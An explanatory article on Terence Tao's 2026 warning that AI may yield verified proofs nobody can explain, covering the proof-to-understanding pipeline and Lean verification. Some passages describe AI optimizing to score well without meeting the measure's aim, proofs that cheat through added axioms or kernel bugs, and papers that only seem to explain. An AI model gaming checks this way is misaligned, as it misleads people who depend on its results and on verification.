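# Terence Tao's warning that AI may produce proofs no one can explain

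## What Tao said, and what it means to prove without understanding

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and perhaps the most famous one alive. In July 2026 he told the International Congress of Mathematicians, in Philadelphia, that artificial intelligence (AI) might soon produce the first major result with a proof that passes every check but that no human can explain. He was describing a gap between proving a statement and understanding it, two things that mathematicians have mostly been able to treat as one.

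Tao is 51. He finished his doctorate at Princeton at 20, moved to UCLA in 1996 and had tenure at 24, as Bumiller recounts in *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'* (2026), a *New York Times* profile. In 2006 he won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He has long seen a role for computers in mathematics. On a panel of prize-winning mathematicians in 2014, he predicted that computers might one day check papers in place of human referees. His forecasts drew more incredulity than another panellist's stated belief that we are not real, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Klowden and Tao described AI as a natural development of the tools people have always made, and argued for keeping it human-centred.

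The congress dates from 1897. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), an association of national mathematical societies and academies, holds it every four years and announces the Fields Medals there. The 2026 meeting ran from 23 to 30 July and drew 3,170 participants. The IMU (2026) counted AI among the meeting's strongest themes, both in research talks and in panels on proof, peer review and teaching. Six of the 214 lectures were public, including Tao's "Mathematics in the Age of AI", which he gave on the evening of the second day. It was part of a programme of free events intended for anyone curious about mathematics (Simons Foundation, *Free Public Events Will Bring the Wonder of Mathematics to Philadelphia*, 2026).

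### The lecture and the essay

Tao gave the warning in a lecture on Friday 24 July, and again in an essay version he posted on arXiv on 17 August. arXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Reports based on the essay tend to date the warning to August.

Tao worded the warning more strongly in the lecture than in the essay. In the lecture, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that we are "very, very close" to a case where somebody proves and verifies a major result "and no human can understand and explain it". In the essay, he wrote that we "may soon be faced" with such a case. The spoken version is a confident forecast, from which a listener could fairly expect a case within a year or two, while the written version commits him only to a possibility. He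 gave no date and named no problem in either.

The word "major" is important because elsewhere in the lecture Tao talked about obscure proofs as if they already existed. "We can have these 100,000-line proofs," he said, in a passage that appears in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, and he added that even the people who typed the prompts might not understand the output. He was therefore predicting the first unexplained machine proof that mathematicians could not ignore, rather than the first of any kind.

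The word "can" is harder to interpret. "No human can explain it" might mean that nobody has managed to explain it yet, or that nobody ever could. The rest of Tao's lecture fits the first reading better. He asked for proofs that people explain well enough for the community to understand, and he would have had little reason to ask for that if he thought it impossible.

### The Working Hypothesis

Tao asked his audience to suppose that AI will soon manage "a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks" and to consider what follows, so most of the lecture did not depend on how close the case really was. The essay calls this assumption the Working Hypothesis and applies it to research-level mathematics. Tao adopts it for the sake of argument, without trying to defend it. He told the congress that anyone who grants it can see that "we now have to think about our goals and our values".

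The dispute Tao set aside was unresolved at the Philadelphia congress, and two of the four new Fields Medallists disagreed about it in public. Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at the work professional mathematicians now do. Yu Deng thought that AI would fill in technical details while people kept supplying new theories and frameworks, and that mathematicians would keep redefining what counts as a technical detail. Tao thought that the purpose of mathematical research was a separate question, which mathematicians had left vague because they had not needed to be precise. He said the various reasons for doing mathematics had long been "aligned" because a person who solved a hard problem usually came to understand something and helped build a community of people who cared about the same problem. If machines do the solving, solutions may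 no longer bring that understanding or help build that community.

The warning needs a further premise besides the Working Hypothesis, that AI improves faster at finding and checking proofs than at making them intelligible to people. If AI systems became as good at explaining proofs as at finding them, the hypothesis would be true but no gap would open. Tao did hold this further premise. In the lecture he traced a result from the first proof to the textbook, and he thought AI was pretty good at the early stages but much less help when people have to evaluate a proof and explain it to each other. This premise is probably the best place to challenge the warning.

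It would now be hard to reject Tao's warning by denying its hypothesis. He assumed it in July for the sake of argument, but by the end of the year it had come true. In September Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which states that large language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". According to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that runs to 17 million lines of computer code. The premise about explanation is still in dispute.

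### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. It becomes a theorem once somebody proves it. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) calls a proof "a rigorous, logical argument". Mathematicians require one however strong the other evidence looks, because a pattern can hold in many cases and then fail. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number (one that only 1 and itself divide) for every whole number n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

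Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose mixed with symbols. They leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and a referee judges whether the omissions are harmless. A formal proof includes every step, written in a precise computer language so that a program can check that each one follows from stated rules. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, and the one most used in the events of 2026 is Lean. Verification means establishing that a proof is correct, whether by referees or by a proof assistant.

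As Tao observed in *Math 2.0* (2026), the slides for a public lecture he gave at Caltech in October, mathematicians disagree about which problems are interesting but broadly agree on what a correct and complete proof is. Few other fields have anything like this agreement, which makes mechanical checking possible. It also makes mathematics unusually useful for training AI, because a machine's answers can be checked without human help.

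### The sum of the first n odd numbers

A small example shows how far apart a proof and an understanding can be. Add up the odd numbers from the beginning:

1 = 1
1 + 3 = 4
1 + 3 + 5 = 9
1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

The totals are the square numbers: 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 3 × 3, 4 × 4. A natural conjecture is that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The nth odd number is 2n − 1, so in symbols the claim is

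1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

The standard proof uses induction, a method for proving something about every whole number. The first step is to check the claim for n = 1, where it is 1 = 1². The next is to suppose that it holds for some number k, so that the first k odd numbers add up to k². Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)². So if the claim holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every whole number, which proves the conjecture.

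In Lean the same argument takes four lines:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The top line states the theorem. Lean counts from 0, so the odd numbers appear as 2i + 1 and the starting case is the empty sum. The line with `zero` proves that case. The last line splits off the final odd number, replaces the sum of the rest with k², and uses a command called `ring` to do the algebra. If Lean accepts these lines, the theorem is true, and a person who has never thought about odd numbers can rely on it.

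That person may still wonder why it is true and what odd numbers have to do with squares. The induction does little to explain this. Somebody even has to guess the answer n² beforehand, because induction can only confirm a formula.

Now look at this square:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Adding an L-shaped border of three cells, the ones marked 2, turns the single cell in the top left corner into a 2 × 2 square. The next border takes five cells, and the one after that takes seven. Enlarging a square with sides of length k takes k cells down one side, k along the other, and one for the corner. That makes 2k + 1, which is always the next odd number. After seeing this, most people find the formula hard to forget.

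The picture can also lead someone who understands it beyond the fact it explains, for example to a question about cubes. To make a k × k × k cube one size bigger, you need three flat layers of k² blocks, three rows of k blocks along the edges where the layers meet, and one block for the corner. That comes to 3k² + 3k + 1, which gives 1, 7, 19, 37 for k = 0, 1, 2, 3. Adding these numbers in order should therefore give cubes, and it does: 1 + 7 = 8, 8 + 19 = 27, and 27 + 37 = 64. Nothing in the four lines of Lean would prompt anyone to look for this. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest essay on Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn argues more generally that people who are missing the crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so there is no clean way to take the answers without the understanding.

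The picture and the algebra are a little closer than they look, because a practised reader sees the L-shaped border in k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². With a proof this short, anyone who has it can work out why the theorem is true in a minute or two. Tao is concerned about proofs of 100,000 lines. Each line might be as easy to follow as the ones above, and a reader could agree with every one and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

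### What Tao did not say

Tao thought that mathematics could come through the change he was warning about, provided that mathematicians worked out a common response. Tsimerman was more pessimistic, suggesting in his own lecture that some version of mathematics as it exists today will be lost, and that it is all right to grieve. Tao compared the situation to the foundational crisis of the early twentieth century, Freiberger and Thomas wrote in *ICM 2026* (2026), their report from the congress. Russell's paradox had exposed a contradiction in the informal set theory that mathematicians were using, and Kurt Gödel later proved that no consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic can settle every arithmetical question. Mathematics came out of that crisis stronger. Tao held to his view in October, after a much rougher few months, telling his Caltech audience that most problems at the current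 frontier remain unsolved even with enormous computing power, and that the supply of harder ones has no end.

Tao was describing AI proofs that are correct and have passed their checks, not wrong ones. Referees are used to incorrect proofs and know how to handle them, but a correct proof that no one can explain is uncomfortable because nobody has grounds to send it back.

In the lecture, Tao criticized current AI tools as "very opaque about their process". He uses such tools himself, and had AI help turn the lecture's slides into the essay. In October he said he would like a future where AI tools help sustain mathematical understanding and the community of people who have it, which suggests he hasn't ruled out AI that can explain its proofs.

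## How Tao argues that more proofs can mean less understanding

Tao's warning follows from an argument about what mathematicians want, and AI enters it only halfway through. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay version of his Philadelphia lecture, asks what the goals of mathematical research are. He knew of no official list, so he drew up a partial one and invited readers to extend it:

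- solving open problems, pure and applied
- developing new theories, structures and techniques
- understanding the world
- building a community of mathematicians and keeping it going
- training the next generation and letting it choose where the subject goes
- adding to a shared body of knowledge
- making things of lasting beauty

Tao told the congress that these goals had long been aligned, and the essay describes how. Somebody would solve a hard problem and invent a technique along the way. Other people would take up the technique, students would learn it, a textbook would follow, and the theory would turn out to be useful somewhere else. So mathematicians could watch one or two goals and assume that the rest were advancing too. Solved problems were a convenient proxy because mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a problem has been solved.

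Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which Tao quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about British monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized this wording. A department that hires people by counting their papers will get more papers, but perhaps no more discoveries, because its staff learn to split one finding into three. A count of solved problems can mislead in the same way once machines solve them.

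### Why AI might pull the goals apart

Tao gives a technical reason and an economic one. The technical reason is that generative AI is "ungrounded". It optimizes for output that looks satisfactory but may not be, so it is unusually good at finding ways to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track.

This describes a bad proof in fluent prose very well. It fits a formal proof less well, because a proof assistant such as Lean rejects any step that does not follow, however good it looks. In the case Tao is worried about, the machine has done what people asked, but they asked for too little. A comparison he made in a talk at Stanford in the spring, between AI systems and genies that grant wishes literally, fits this case better. Klowden and Tao give an early example in a footnote. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International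 Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs that were correct but full of redundant or inexplicable steps.

The economic reason is that AI companies profit from achievements they can demonstrate, quote and turn into a benchmark, and solved problems suit them better than anything else on Tao's list. One example is the website erdosproblems.com, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched in 2023 to track the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had scattered through more than a thousand papers. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that the AI labs realized such a list "could effectively be a benchmark". In May, a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each, but nobody has a comparable figure for what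 it costs to get a problem understood.

In September, Tao and the other Fields Medallists who signed the declaration on AI went further than the essay, warning that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

### Five attempts to state one goal

To find out what the proxy leaves out, Tao tries to write down the goal of problem solving and revises it each time it fails. His first, obvious version is to solve as many open problems as possible. That fails because it rewards wrong answers, a problem much older than AI. Mathematicians with a public email address receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

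So the goal becomes to solve problems and verify the solutions. AI helps with verification too, through autoformalization, in which it translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal proof. But a long proof can pass the check even if nobody understands it, and Tao gives his warning at this point in the essay.

His third version therefore adds exposition, meaning that mathematicians must be able to communicate the result clearly and understand it. This is still not enough, because a paper can be correct and readable but never used. Other mathematicians have to absorb the result and build it into their own work, which Tao calls digestion. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but Tao insists that they and their tools cannot optimize this stage alone. It depends on other people, including the volunteer editors and referees, who get little credit.

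The fourth version requires the community to digest and accept the result, but not to put it into textbook form. A newly published theorem usually appears in the form in which somebody first proved it. In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, find what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest, the least suited to AI and the most valuable. AI developers also depend on it, because their models learned mathematics from theories that people had reworked in this way.

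The fifth version includes all of this, and Tao puts a question mark after "final attempt". Getting from problem to solution looked like a single step but now takes five, of which only the first was ever an explicit goal: finding a proof, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalization.

Real mathematics is less orderly than this chain. People find errors while writing up a proof, and sometimes discover a better proof while digesting a bad one. Tao admits the chain may be oversimplified. It also covers only problem solving, and he says theory building matters at least as much and needs its own analysis.

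### Earlier versions of the argument

Months earlier, in March, Klowden and Tao had written that mathematicians would increasingly find the ability to prove theorems "decoupled" from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proofs. A formal proof covers only the deductive core of an argument. It leaves out what they call the penumbra, which is why the argument works, whether it extends to other settings, and how somebody might have thought of it. Human authors tend to supply this without being asked. An AI trained only for formal correctness might omit it and produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but teach the reader very little.

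Klowden and Tao also foresaw a flood of papers that were correct and new but built nobody's intuition. They thought the effort of finding a proof had prevented this in the past, because it led people to choose problems that their colleagues found interesting. At that time they still considered deep conjectures out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. That judgement became outdated on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points in the plane.

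In his Stanford keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, given between the two papers, Tao separated a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, from implicit goals that people meet without having to state them. These include learning which technique deals with which difficulty, noticing the natural next questions, and becoming better mathematicians. He divided problem solving into three stages: generation, verification and digestion. Until about a year earlier, all three had been hard, and someone who spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the work of checking and digesting it too. AI had since sped up generation and verification, he said, while digestion "has not budged".

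The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reported that at Stanford he also proposed measuring success by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". He predicted that AI would soon solve a problem people care about in a way that left nobody able to give that talk. He gave this warning a few months before the congress heard it.

The essay divides digestion into finer steps than Tao did at Stanford, which weakens one part of his claim. At Stanford, he described everything after verification as stuck. By August, he expected AI to become considerably better at exposition, and he based his argument mainly on community acceptance and canonicalization.

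### From proof scarcity to proof abundance

In a Mastodon post, Tao described mathematics as moving from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance. When proofs are hard to find, anyone who finds an important one can expect readers. As they become abundant, they arrive faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. Unverified proofs pile up, as do verified proofs that nobody has written up readably. There are more good write-ups than volunteer referees can handle, and journals publish too many papers for anyone to work into a definitive form. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and the custom of crediting whoever is first all date from the era of scarcity.

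Tao's main evidence was the Erdős site. A wiki page there tracks AI contributions, and its "pending assessment" section used to contain one or two claimed solutions at a time. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring, it had nearly twenty. Tao read out a typical submission during his talk at Stanford. Its author had used GPT-5 many times and run several AI checks, but had no time to verify the details and would be grateful for comments. Volunteers were once willing to spend an hour on a message like that. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages after having AI find the proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

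Twenty submissions is not many, and most of them were waiting for someone to check them, which comes before digesting them. Tao acknowledged that requiring a Lean certificate would help, though he expected a flood of formal proofs to follow. The backlog also reflects the site's policy on AI. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, has a much stricter policy and has had neither the contributions nor the backlog.

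People and proof assistants evidently checked many more proofs than before, but the queue still grew. In the 20 months up to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved. By Tao's count, about 380 had been solved by that September, and Quanta Magazine counted 565 in early August 2026. The monthly rate between those two counts was roughly three times the earlier one, although some of the increase comes from old proofs that people or AI tools rediscovered.

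arXiv was also under strain by then. In July it warned authors that they could be suspended for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, a response to what CERN Courier (2026) called a rising tide of AI-generated submissions.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, which left more than 200 that somebody still had to check some other way. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried, which leaves very little for anyone hoping to learn how it found the other 362.

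### An example with made-up numbers

A small model with made-up numbers shows why finding proofs faster may not help. In it, a field can find 100 proofs a year, verify 150, write up 120 and digest 100. One in ten digested results deserves a place in the textbooks, and the field can add 10 a year. No backlog forms, and mathematicians come to understand 100 new results every year.

Now AI makes the first stage ten times faster and leaves the others alone.

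| Stage | Capacity per year | Results that get through | Added to the backlog each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Verification | 150 | 150 | 850 |
| Exposition | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Digestion | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Canonicalization | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With AI, mathematicians now find 1,000 proofs a year but still understand only 100, so the backlog grows by 900 a year. After five years, 4,500 proofs have yet to be understood. Mathematicians have understood 500 results and put 50 in textbooks, as many as they would have without AI.

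The number of results understood each year is the smallest of the first four capacities:

understood = min(finding, verification, exposition, digestion) = min(1,000, 150, 120, 100) = 100.

Suppose autoformalization then makes verification ten times faster as well. All 1,000 proofs pass their checks, but 880 still need a write-up and 20 need to be digested. The yearly backlog is still 900, but most of it now consists of proofs that are certainly correct and that nobody has explained. If exposition also becomes ten times faster, 900 readable papers a year will still need somebody to absorb them.

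In the model, all results count equally, which makes the outcome look worse than it might be. Mathematicians who can digest only 100 results would rather choose them from 1,000 than take whatever 100 turn up. If they choose well, they could understand the same number of theorems and learn more from them.

### How understanding could actually fall

So far understanding has only failed to rise. For it to fall, AI has to reduce the field's capacity to digest proofs, which could happen because the people who find a proof are often the ones who digest it. Suppose that this is true of 60 of the 100 results digested each year, and that these people came to understand the result while finding it. Once machines do the finding, the field will digest only 40 results a year if these people give up, but it might digest 150 if they spend the time saved on other proofs.

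Which of these happens depends on what mathematicians get rewarded for, and Tao is pessimistic about the current rewards. At Stanford he described an "incentive gap". Suppose, he said, that an AI produces a million lines of messy Lean code proving the classification of finite simple groups, the enormous theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Mathematicians would know for certain that the classification is true. But far fewer people would volunteer to write a clean, modular version that others could learn from, because nobody could be first anymore. He made a similar point about roads. If cars get faster on streets built before the automobile, traffic gets worse, and the network may carry fewer people than before.

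A few people have already reacted, in opposite ways. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them, since "there is no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, takes ideas from a language model, digests them, and writes proofs that he says are simpler, more general and easier to read than the model's. These are only two people, but Alon has the deeper expertise, and if mathematicians like him stopped while those like van Doorn continued, the field would probably digest less.

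AI may also leave fewer good open problems to work on. In September, in a comment that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, Tao wrote that people were mining these problems in a non-renewable way. Even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a rush to "flatten" it with AI before the original project had reached its potential. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. That would damage digestion too, since people learn much about one another's methods while a problem is still open.

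### If AI speeds up the later stages too

The argument depends mostly on the premise that some stage after verification will still move at human speed. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, challenged this premise in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. He asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not at the rest of the work.

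Tao has partly conceded this, since he expects AI exposition to improve, but he concedes much less about digestion. When somebody at Stanford asked whether developers could train AI to digest proofs by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its output, he said, "My short answer is no." He said models would learn to score well and might write papers that seem to explain a proof but emphasize the wrong things. He added that some papers turn out to be important only years later, through a connection to another field, so their importance can't be scored at the time. At the same symposium, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that people might outsource thinking within a few years, but not understanding, because "you have to do the understanding for yourself".

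A good explanation can cut a month's reading to a week, so the pace of understanding isn't fixed, even though Bubeck is right that nobody can understand a proof on another person's behalf. Suppose that in the made-up field, verification and exposition can handle all 1,000 proofs and AI tutors triple the rate of digestion. Mathematicians would then understand 300 results a year instead of 100, while another 700 joined the backlog. Understanding can therefore grow along with the backlog, so the queue on the Erdős site alone is not proof that mathematicians understand less than they did.

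Some digestion also happens faster than Tao's account suggests. Two days after OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used the trick himself, and recognizing a familiar idea is only the beginning of digestion. Still, his example shows that some machine proofs contain ideas that a reader with the right background can pick out almost at once.

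A questioner at Stanford raised Szemerédi's theorem, a 1970s result about regular patterns in sets of whole numbers. The first proof was notoriously hard to follow, but mathematicians later found more illuminating ones. Tao agreed that the same could happen with AI proofs and said it was beginning to happen. But he objected that with 10 or 100 results of that size, and only one Timothy Gowers (who found one of the later proofs) to digest them, most would have to wait. His argument holds even if mathematicians digest proofs faster, as long as the rate of finding them rises even more. The share of results they understand would then fall, though the number could still rise.

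All of this assumes that the understanding has to be human. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do many new things with them. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" understanding and application to AI models as well. Someone who is happy to do so can accept Tao's whole argument without being troubled by its conclusion.

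### Whether solving and understanding were ever so close

Some critics think the link between proof and understanding had weakened long before AI. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued this in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He also cited the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. Doğan agreed that mathematics is about understanding but criticized its institutions, because departments count papers and judge young researchers by their publication lists. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

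Tao's own work supports some of this. Klowden and Tao admit that referees do not always check long papers line by line, and that experts often judge an argument by whether it "smells" right. At Stanford, Tao said that human authors sometimes neglect the implicit goals too, and that referees and later books only partly make up for it.

These points are evidence against the idea that all the goals of mathematics once advanced together, but they don't make the number of papers a good measure of understanding. If it was a poor measure when each paper took a person months of work, it will be a worse one when a proof costs a few hundred dollars. Doğan's criticism strengthens the argument, because it implies that universities as well as AI companies are pursuing a badly chosen target.

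Nguyen's example suggests that the loss would be smaller than it sounds, because a theorem can be very useful to people who have never read its proof. But the people who wrote the classification understood their own parts, so a mathematician who relies on it without having read it can still ask a specialist about the part that matters. If a machine finds a proof and nobody digests it, mathematicians who rely on it will have no specialist to ask.

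## How a computer can certify a proof nobody has read

A mathematician with no specialist to ask can still have a proof assistant check a proof. Without such software, Tao's warning would matter little, because mathematicians could refuse to accept a proof that none of them could follow.

### From a statement to a certificate

Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics already formalized in Lean. Thomas Hales (2026) reported in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the library had nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can cite any of these theorems instead of proving it again.

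Next, a person or an AI supplies a proof. It usually consists of commands called tactics, such as `ring`, which did the algebra for the sum of odd numbers. A tactic is a program that may search, guess or call other software. Lean turns the result into a complete proof made of elementary steps. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final checking, then accepts or rejects each step.

These steps are very small. Lean's definition of addition for whole numbers amounts to two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 applies the second rule twice, turning 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1 and then into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1. The first rule replaces 2 + 0 with 2, and adding 1 twice gives 4.

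Lean handles longer arguments by treating proofs as a kind of data. Every object in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel rejects a proof of the wrong statement, much as many programming languages reject a word given to a function that takes a number.

The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how a proof was found or whether its author is a Fields Medallist or a language model. If a tactic has a bug and produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), wrote in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel has to do this on its own, because an attacker could bypass the rest of Lean. Human readers, by contrast, tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's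 *From Trust to Verification*.

A proof's length doesn't affect the verdict either, only the computing time. The kernel applies the same rules to the millionth step as to the first, while a referee gets tired. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the newer kernels checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

### Buzzard's four questions

"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. On 12 November 2026 he published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog with four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

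1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Only a person can decide whether the formal statement matches the informal one, because the informal one exists only in prose and in mathematicians' heads. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the result. A slip that made the statement too easy would be worse, because the kernel would certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

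A similar problem nearly affected the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the function ζ(s) equals zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but Mathlib's version must have a value everywhere, and Lean follows the convention that 1/0 = 0. As a result, ζ(1) got a meaningless value that nobody had chosen or knew. If it had been 0, the first formal statement of the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, call the episode "somewhat embarrassing". A delicate calculation showed that the value is about −0.98, so the statement was all right.

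An expert can usually check a short statement quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. By November the AI company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, much like the one Tao had imagined at Stanford. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

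Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with some Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Code compiles when Lean processes all of it without errors. An ordinary laptop can do this quickly for a short proof. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't claim anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians have no such machine and would have to take someone else's word that the proof compiles.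 One formal proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura admits that Lean's current way of rechecking proofs with separate kernels does not scale to projects of that size.

**Proving the right statement.** Code can compile and still cheat. Lean accepts these two lines:

```
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : ℕ, n = 0
theorem one_is_zero : 1 = 0 := shortcut 1
```

The first line assumes that every natural number is 0, and the second correctly deduces that 1 is 0. The kernel works correctly here, because it only checks what follows from the assumptions. The command `#print axioms` exposes the trick by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For a proof without such tricks, the list should contain at most three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users write for a missing part of a proof.

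A subtler way to cheat is to change what the symbols in the statement mean. To rule this out, someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI proofs that nobody has reviewed.

**Bugs in the kernel.** On 25 July 2026, the day after Tao's lecture, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel. De Moura explained that the official kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition.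 Nanoda did check that part but had a different bug, which a newer version had already fixed. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using such checkers to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes turned up in a deliberate search and not in a proof that somebody had put forward. But a false proof passes only if every kernel that checks it has a gap that lets it through, and the false Collatz proof needed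 two unrelated gaps.

Lean has since added four more kernels to its official release, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked this proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counted 36 checkers in all by December. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

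So a serious error is most likely to be in the statement. Nine days after Buzzard's post, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used his questions as its criteria.

### A thousand sums of four squares

A proof can pass all these tests without containing anything that most people would call a reason. Take the claim that every whole number from 1 to 1,000 is a sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square. A computer can search for the squares and print a table:

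7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1
310 = 289 + 16 + 4 + 1
999 = 961 + 25 + 9 + 4
1,000 = 900 + 100 + 0 + 0

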